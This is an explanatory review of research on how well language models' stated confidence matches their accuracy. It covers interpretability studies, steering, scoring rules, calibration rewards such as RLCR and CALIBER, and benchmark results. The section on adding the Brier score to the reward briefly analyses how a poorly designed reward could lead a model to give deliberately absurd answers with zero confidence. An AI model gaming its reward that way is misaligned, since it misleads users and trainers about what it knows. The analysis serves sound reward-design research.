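### Looking for the source of overconfidence

A model may retrieve an estimate correctly and still report too high a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

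For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the right one. For example, a model answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and they changed this to "politician". Any difference in the model's computation between the two versions must then come from the changed answer.

To measure confidence before the model writes a number, they compared the scores of tokens that begin high and low ratings:

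L = average score for high ratings − average score for low ratings

The high ratings were 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and the low ones were 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Because L is the difference between the high and low scores, it doesn't change when all scores rise or fall equally, and an intervention that damages the high scores lowers L only if the low scores fall less. When the researchers swapped answers, the change in L correlated with the change in stated confidence, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

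Zhao and colleagues kept only the cases in which inserting the right answer sharply lowered L. They then treated the network as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the connections between them as edges. For each edge, they multiplied the difference in its signal between the two versions by the sensitivity of L to that signal. They averaged the sensitivity over several points between the versions, much as Integrated Gradients does for input features.

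The 3,000 highest-scoring edges made up less than 0.6% of each network, but keeping only about that many preserved at least 70% of the difference in L between the two versions. Removing the 3,000 edges cut L by 74% to 79% in both models on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. On PopQA, Qwen's L fell from 10.05 to 2.13. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and many were the same across datasets. Some early components scored highly, but ablating them individually had no effect, so they probably only pass information on.

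### Wrong answers or just the model's own answers?

It may seem odd that a model becomes less confident when its wrong answer is replaced with the right one. A further experiment on Qwen helps to explain this. The researchers tried four replacements for each wrong answer and measured the average change in L:

| Replacement for "architect" | Example | Change in L |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | politician | −8.50 |
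| Another wording of the right answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by about the same amount, and the search found mostly the same components each time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

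This may be because the components produce high confidence whenever an answer agrees with the model's beliefs. If a model believes that Feilden was an architect, it should be less confident in any other answer, including the right one. If so, the high confidence is misleading in these cases only because the beliefs are wrong, and it would be more accurate to describe the components as producing confidence in general rather than overconfidence.

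### Does the correction preserve useful information?

The researchers next changed the ten highest-ranked components in two ways while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average from the conversations with the right answer inserted. Steering subtracted part of the average difference between the original and changed conversations.

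On PopQA, steering at strength 0.5 reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. For Llama, the best setting depends on the measure:

| Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering at 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering at 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering at 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering at 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Ablation has the lowest ECE, but its Brier score may be no better than that of a constant forecast. Giving the model's overall accuracy p as the confidence for every answer yields a Brier score of p(1 − p), which equals ablation's score when p is about 20%. So if Llama got about a fifth of the questions right, its ratings after ablation were no more useful than writing "20%" after every answer. They would beat a constant forecast only if its accuracy was clearly higher.

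The rest of the table suggests that ablation removed useful information. Between strengths 0.5 and 0.6, ECE improves but the Brier score gets worse. Better calibration should lower the Brier score, so the ratings must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. At higher strengths the Brier score hardly changes, as it would if most ratings had moved close to a single value, and ablation gives nearly the same Brier score. Steering at 0.5 is therefore a better correction than ablation, even though its ECE is more than three times as high.

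Qwen's steered ratings did slightly better than a constant forecast. Its average stated confidence was 66.1% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.492, which implies an accuracy of about 17% if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. Always forecasting 17% would give a Brier score of about 0.14, compared with 0.130 for the steered ratings.

These results also weaken the argument that better calibration confirms the components' role. When a model's stated confidence is 66% and its accuracy is 17%, almost any change that lowers its ratings will improve ECE. The experiments that removed edges and single components are better evidence of that role. As a practical correction, Platt scaling did at least as well as steering, with an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. It needs labelled answers, but so does choosing the best steering strength. Zhao and colleagues do not claim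 to outperform such methods.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares what a model's hidden states indicate about its accuracy with what they indicate about its stated confidence. The study tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three prompts. One asked only for an answer, one only for a confidence rating, and one for both.

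For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict the share that were right. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it didn't have to answer. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

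Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating confidence. The angle between the directions is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and in so many dimensions even random directions are nearly at right angles. Probes with perpendicular directions can also make identical predictions. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and one that uses only the second have a cosine similarity of 0, but their outputs always agree. Miao and Ungar also trained their two probes on hidden states from different prompts, which could account for some of the difference in direction.

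Miao and Ungar also compared directions computed by subtracting average hidden states. For confidence, they subtracted the average for low ratings from the average for high ratings, and they did the same for accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But their joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Being asked for a solution may matter, but the result doesn't show that the reasoning itself distorts confidence.

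Steering provides stronger evidence that the confidence direction affects the confidence a model states. In Llama, steering could lower the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18% or raise it to 86%. A direction found on mathematics problems also changed ratings on other kinds of questions, though only slightly in Qwen. These interventions were large, up to 75% of the average size of a hidden state, compared with at most 15% in the main experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

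Miao and Ungar also used steering to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they chose the steering strength that would make the model state a confidence close to the probe's estimate of accuracy. In Mistral, this reduced ECE on mathematics problems from 0.351 to 0.033. However, the accuracy information comes from the probe, so a developer who can train the probe could show its estimate directly, without the extra run of the model.

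### How far the findings agree

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) interprets the three studies together as evidence of a readout failure, in which the model has useful information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In Cacioli's own measurements on Gemma 3 4B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.837, while stated confidence had only 0.554.

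The studies by Kumaran and Zhao both suggest that stated confidence depends on the particular answer, and that later layers turn information about the answer into a rating. If this information mainly reflects how well the answer agrees with the model's own beliefs, its usefulness depends on how often those beliefs are right. Gemma 3 27B answered 77% of its TriviaQA questions correctly, so an answer that agreed with its beliefs was often right. Agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct answer for Qwen on PopQA, where most of its answers were wrong.

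Miao and Ungar's results are harder to combine with the others because their main confidence prompt doesn't include an answer. The model therefore can't retrieve an evaluation of one and has to judge from the question alone, which may involve a different mechanism. Their results support the general claim that hidden states contain information about accuracy that is missing from the stated number, but they don't show that this information is lost in the components that Zhao and colleagues identified.

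All these experiments used models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the hidden states. Experiments on models of this size can show that a mechanism exists and how to test for it, but not how strong it is in much larger models. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which is also small. Miao and Ungar leave open whether their findings hold at larger scales. Results may also differ for models that reason at length, since long reasoning changed one of the main results in Magistral.

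Some of the tests need only text, so users can try them on larger models whose hidden states aren't available. A user can replace the model's answer with another plausible one, or present the model's answer as their own, and ask for a new confidence rating. If the rating changes when only the apparent author changes, the stated confidence partly reflects who seems to have given the answer rather than how likely it is to be right.

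## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Steering and Platt scaling correct a model's stated confidence after training. Developers can also try to train the model to state calibrated confidence. This requires changing what training rewards, because the usual way of grading answers doesn't reward a model for expressing uncertainty.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing is then always the best policy. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Of ten popular tests they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who train or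 select models for high scores on such tests therefore favour models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, apparently by mistake. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

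Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers in a similar way. The proposal mainly adds a stated threshold to every question, so a model could adapt to it. Asking the same question at several thresholds would also give a rough estimate of the model's confidence. For example, a model that answers at a threshold of 0.5 but declines at 0.75 is acting as if its confidence were between the two. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models adapt correctly, and they don't report training a model with these penalties.

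### What ordinary training does to calibration

A language model first learns to predict text, and its output probabilities are often fairly well calibrated at this stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that if multiplying all the high probabilities by some factor would reduce the loss, training can still make that change, so a well-trained model should have little left to gain from it. This argument rules out only one kind of overall mismatch, so it doesn't guarantee a low ECE.

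Later training can undo this calibration. The best-known evidence is from 2023, when OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but much less so after reinforcement learning. For chatbots at the time, reinforcement learning relied largely on preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer a confident tone, this training rewards it even when the answer is wrong. However, OpenAI's result concerned output probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2023 study, which found that the stated confidence of preference-trained models was better calibrated than their output probabilities.

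Reasoning models usually receive a further kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, regardless of stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA and then asked for its confidence. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets. Isha Puri, one of Damani's co-authors, says in the MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration, but in these results calibration worsened only on the other datasets.

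After training, the model's ECE was almost exactly the same as its error rate, which was 37% on the HotpotQA questions and 46% on the others. This happens when a model states a confidence of nearly 100% for every answer, and it explains both changes. ECE on HotpotQA fell only because accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a different 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on mathematics. The model's error rate and ECE were both 0.211. Its AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502, so its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609.

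### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues developed RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) at MIT to make the reward depend on confidence. The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses how the answer might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.5, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

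Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. Its expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), by the same algebra that makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the answer's chance of being right, and it is then p². An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64 if the model states 0.8, and 0.60 if it states 1. An answer with a 30% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

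Without the correctness term, a model could get a higher reward by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 than by giving an answer that is probably right. The best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right would be −p(1 − p), which is −0.16 when p is 0.8 but 0 when the answer is certain to be wrong. The term also has to be large enough. If a right answer earned only half a point, the best expected reward would be p² − p/2, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5, so an absurd answer would still score higher than an answer in that range.

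Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty brings the problem back, although that is also a proper scoring rule. The reward would be 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With an accurate confidence, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is sure to be wrong scores 0, while one with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19, on average. An honest attempt scores higher on average than a deliberate error only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Increasing the reward for right answers reduces this problem but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Even with 5 points for a right answer, the expected reward would fall as the chance of being right rose from 0 to about 0.7%, though that range may be too small to matter in practice.

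### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The derivation shows which outputs get the highest reward, but not whether training will produce them or whether the confidence will still be accurate on other kinds of questions. For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training data would include questions the model couldn't reliably answer. The model attempted each question 32 times, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

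The table compares RLCR with the original model, correctness-only training, and a separate classifier that estimates the confidence of the correctness-only model. The classifier is another fine-tuned copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, so it roughly doubles the computing resources needed.

| | Original model | Correctness only | With separate classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
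| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other datasets: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Six other datasets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The improvement in discrimination was smaller. A constant forecast of 62.1% would have had a Brier score of 0.235, so RLCR's 0.21 is only about a tenth better. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, higher than RLCR's. Token probability was badly overconfident, but temperature scaling, which takes little compute, might have corrected much of that, and the comparison doesn't include it. On the other datasets, token probability's AUROC fell to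 0.60, well below RLCR's 0.68.

RLCR's advantage was less clear when the researchers trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). A version of RLCR that first learned from 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis matched the classifier's AUROC, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the original model.

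Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. When the HotpotQA model skipped the written analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The analysis also more than doubled the length of RLCR's responses on HotpotQA.

Another test checked whether the confidences were consistent with each other. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences in different answers to it shouldn't add up to more than 1. A model would break this rule if, for instance, it answered "1912" with a confidence of 0.8 in one attempt and "1915" with 0.7 in the next. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

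Other researchers have also improved calibration with RLCR's reward. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use the same formula in expanded form, with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. In their tests on factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Finlay and colleagues found that RLCR greatly improved calibration in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. But the larger model's accuracy on GPQA was 42.8% with RLCR and 59.9% with correctness-only training, so RLCR can leave a model less accurate on unfamiliar questions than correctness-only training does.

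### One estimate before reasoning and one after

Finlay and colleagues at Cohere Labs argue that the right target for confidence depends on when the model states it. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would answer the question correctly, while after reasoning it can judge the answer it produced. With their method, CALIBER, they train the model to give both estimates, each with its own target. If six of eight attempts at a question are right, the target for the first estimate is 0.75 in all eight attempts. The target for the second is 1 in the six right attempts and 0 in the two wrong ones.

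The first estimate is hard to train alongside the others. Training compares attempts at the same question, and if the model states nearly the same first estimate in every attempt, the rewards for it hardly differ. When this happened, the estimates collapsed to a handful of values. To prevent this, the researchers rewarded only the first estimate and the required format for the first 400 of 500 training steps in the 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps in the 30-billion-parameter model.

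CALIBER's second estimate is the one in the table, which shows results on mathematics questions like those used in training:

| | 7B: ECE | 7B: Brier | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: Brier | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
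| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

CALIBER did best on all three measures in the smaller model. In the larger one, RLCR had the better Brier score and AUROC, and the differences in ECE were tiny. The researchers used these same questions to choose which version of each trained model to report, so all the figures may be slightly too good.

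In the larger model, CoCA-lite, which states its confidence only before reasoning, performs about as well as if it gave every answer the same confidence. It was right 82.8% of the time, and always stating 82.8% would give a Brier score of 0.142, almost the same as its actual 0.143. Its low ECE of 0.023 is therefore almost no evidence that its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

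The evidence for CALIBER is stronger on unfamiliar questions. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.093 in the smaller model and 0.025 in the larger one, compared with 0.127 and 0.090 for the best competitor. But the smaller model's Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the smaller model was right only 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.296, so its average stated confidence was at most about 35%. This ECE is far better than the 0.789 from correctness-only training, but the model's stated confidence would still badly mislead a user.

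To check whether matching the targets to the two positions mattered, the researchers swapped them. On mathematics, the smaller model did about equally well either way. On all three unfamiliar datasets, both models had a higher ECE with the swapped targets. The gaps were large for the 30-billion-parameter model, whose ECE on GPQA was 0.143 with swapped targets and 0.025 with the original ones, although a difference in the length of the first training stage may explain part of the gaps.

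### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR and CALIBER add up all the rewards and apply the total to everything the model wrote. If two attempts contain the same sound reasoning and the same right answer, but one states a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.4, RLCR gives them total rewards of 0.99 and 0.64. Training then discourages the whole second attempt relative to the first, including its reasoning, although only its stated confidence was worse.

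Finlay and colleagues describe two other 2026 methods that avoid this, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) and Co-optimized Confidence and Answers (CoCA). Both apply the correctness reward only to the tokens that produce the answer, and the calibration reward only to those that state the confidence. In the example, both attempts would get full credit for their reasoning, and the second would be penalized only for stating 0.4. In principle, this separation also removes the incentive for deliberate errors, because a better calibration score no longer reinforces the answer that made it possible.

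The table doesn't show whether this separation works better. The versions marked "lite" leave it out because Finlay and colleagues wanted to compare only the position of the confidence and its training target. DCPO-lite's target is the average of the single attempt's result and the success rate of all attempts at the question. Its good results are evidence for using this average, not for separating the rewards.

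A model can also be trained to flag doubt while it is still reasoning. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to write a special marker when it was uncertain, so that other software could look up the missing fact. Without the marker, a right answer earned 5 points and a wrong answer lost 2. With it, a right answer earned 3.5 points and a wrong answer earned 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues also imply a confidence threshold.

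After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% on six sets of factual questions. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the gain probably has little to do with uncertainty. Before training, only 59% of responses contained the required answer line, and about 30% of those were right. After training, nearly all responses contained the line, and 28.5% were right.

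### A planned experiment that failed

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to train the model on example answers with suitable confidences. Cacioli tested this on Gemma 3 4B and preregistered the plan, including which results would count as failure. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of right answers determined the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Under the plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers.

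On 1,000 new questions, training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. The registered plan called for stopping after this result.

Cacioli then ran an unplanned experiment with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with randomly shuffled confidences reached only 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not just from practice with the format. But the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 percentage points, and the probe Cacioli had fitted to the original model still discriminated better, with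 an AUROC of 0.837.

Cacioli describes the result as distilling self-consistency, and compares it with the ten-sample score's AUROC of 0.999. That comparison is misleading because the ten-sample score counts correct answers, which requires the answer key, while ordinary self-consistency counts only agreement among the samples.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions suggests that models may learn something narrower than how to judge their own knowledge. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), using ten small open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model, together with a probe, to predict before answering a multiple-choice question how much probability it would give the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the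 test questions came from different categories than the training questions.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure comes from the probe and not from a number the model wrote, so the comparison overstates the effect of training on stated confidence.

The researchers then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which they define as

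output consistency = 1 − H/log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.03 each. Its output consistency is 0.71 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy on the question, meaning the probability it gives the right option, is 0.91 if the favoured option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong.

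On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence formed a U when plotted against accuracy. It was high for questions that the model reliably got right, but also for many with an accuracy near zero, because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It was lowest where the model's answers were split between options. Confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, although accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

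Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to the test questions, which closely resembled the training questions even though they came from a separate category. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their confidence followed output consistency. Across all datasets, the further a question was from the training questions in meaning, the closer confidence came to output consistency. The models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

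On questions similar to its training data, a model can learn how often it is right, for example that it usually gets a certain type of multiplication wrong. On other questions it has no such record, and its best evidence may be how strongly it favors one answer over others. If so, it will be as confident in a wrong answer that it strongly favors as in a right one.

This confidence can still be calibrated, as a constant forecast can, if it matches how often such firm answers are right. But the confident errors then look the same as the right answers. More training on other topics may correct the overall level of confidence without helping a user find the errors. Finding them would take outside evidence, such as a different model or a reference work.

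The same may not be true of RLCR or CALIBER. Yax and colleagues studied factual questions answered without written reasoning, and their models estimated confidence before answering. A model that has worked through a problem may notice a mistake that its first estimate couldn't reflect. CALIBER provides slight evidence of this. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by about 5 percentage points during reasoning when the answer was right and fell by about 4 when it was wrong.

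Developers can test for this limitation by asking the trained model each question ten times, keeping only the questions to which it always gives the same answer, and computing AUROC on those. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the training hasn't taught the model to recognize its consistent errors, however low its ECE is.

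## How well stated confidence matches accuracy in current models

Most people use models as their developers released them, without special training on confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Five were reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and six were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have replaced them, but few later studies cover as many tasks.

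On most of the question sets, the prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option. On average, they stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. If every question counts equally, the paper's results for the separate sets imply about 81% and 72%, which is still a gap of nine percentage points.

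The average conceals large differences between tasks. Each cell shows accuracy first and average confidence second, in per cent:

| Question set | All 11 models | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96 / 91 | 97 / 92 | 98 / 83 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94 / 82 | 93 / 79 | 98 / 76 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82 / 92 | 85 / 93 | 86 / 83 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59 / 84 | 36 / 86 | 97 / 82 |
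| HaluEval (rating supplied answers) | 52 / 69 | 52 / 76 | 52 / 54 |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 53 / 61 | 55 / 60 | 54 / 54 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others. Psychologists have described this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. In an extreme case, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% on reading comprehension to 36% on logic puzzles, while its confidence rose from 79% to 86%. The same puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident about them.

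Michael and colleagues compared the sets by difficulty only after seeing the results, and the sets also differ in other ways. HaluEval's 52% is the share of supplied answers that were right, not a measure of difficulty. The researchers also kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

### Questions with a known probability

LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues developed for the study, varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses the age at death. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider range makes the question easier.

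The correct probability comes from US life tables, which list the chance q(i) that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the chance of surviving to age i is

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) · (1 − q(a + 1)) · … · (1 − q(i − 1))

The chance of dying at age i is then S(i) · q(i). If the model guesses age k with a range of r years, the probability that it is right is the sum over the ages in the range:

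p = Σ S(i) · q(i), for i from k − r to k + r

Suppose a woman has reached 98, and her chances of dying at 98, 99 and 100, if she reaches each age, are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 (invented figures). A guess that she will die at 99, give or take a year, is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79. A model that states 0.9 for this guess is overconfident by 0.11.

LifeEval can measure the error on every question without the noise of individual outcomes. The preregistered plan was instead to mark each guess as right or wrong.

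The models were overconfident when a guess had to be within one year, stating an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident when it had to be within 20 years, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. All but the smallest model guessed nearly as well as possible, and were right at least 53% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses.

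Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. They define difficulty as 1 minus the probability of the best possible guess. If a model always makes the best guess but never changes its confidence, each extra point of difficulty adds one point of overconfidence, so the slope is 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.053. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73.

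Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A language model that checked the written reasoning found strong signs of recalling specific table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and almost none of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Yet the two Claude models were also well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063, compared with an average of 0.150 for the chat models. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain the reasoning models' whole advantage.

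### How difficulty alone changes the result

A model can look well or badly calibrated depending only on which questions an evaluator chooses. Suppose its stated confidence is always 0.35 plus half its true chance of being right:

| True chance of being right | Stated confidence | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | Underconfident by 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | Overconfident by 0.20 |

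An evaluator who used only the middle kind of question would find perfect calibration. If the model's accuracy on the hard questions rose from 0.3 to 0.6, its overconfidence would shrink from 0.20 to 0.05, and its calibration would seem to improve even though it arrived at its confidence in the same way as before.

The hard-easy effect is sometimes unavoidable. If a model can't tell which questions are hard, it does best by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which is too high for the hard ones and too low for the easy ones. This explanation doesn't apply to LifeEval, where the difficulty is visible in the question. Guessing an age at death to within a year is clearly harder than guessing it to within 20 years.

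*Beyond Confidence* (2026) estimated how likely 12 models were to succeed at tasks from the models' own ratings of their confidence, their ability and the effort required. On the standard tasks, the confidence ratings were 10 to 41 percentage points too high for 11 of the models and 2.5 points too low for the other, a Claude model. The estimates based on effort were often closer to the models' actual accuracy, but on a harder set of tasks they shifted towards overconfidence for all 12 models. The GPT model's error, for example, rose from 1.5 to 25.7 points.

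Models can also be underconfident on difficult questions. ConfidenceBench, a 200-question test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, includes questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The stronger models stated about 25% confidence on these questions but picked the right option more often than that. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among the four options, which probably made it easier for the models to identify their answers as guesses.

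People also misjudge how likely they are to be right, but they may do so less than models. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live contests between people and models on questions whose clues gradually became easier. The people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

### Does longer reasoning help?

LifeEval suggests that reasoning models are better calibrated, but the models Michael and colleagues compared also differ in size and training. All of them, including the chat models, had to reason briefly before answering. On SciQ, average ECE was almost the same, at 0.06 for the reasoning models and 0.07 for the others.

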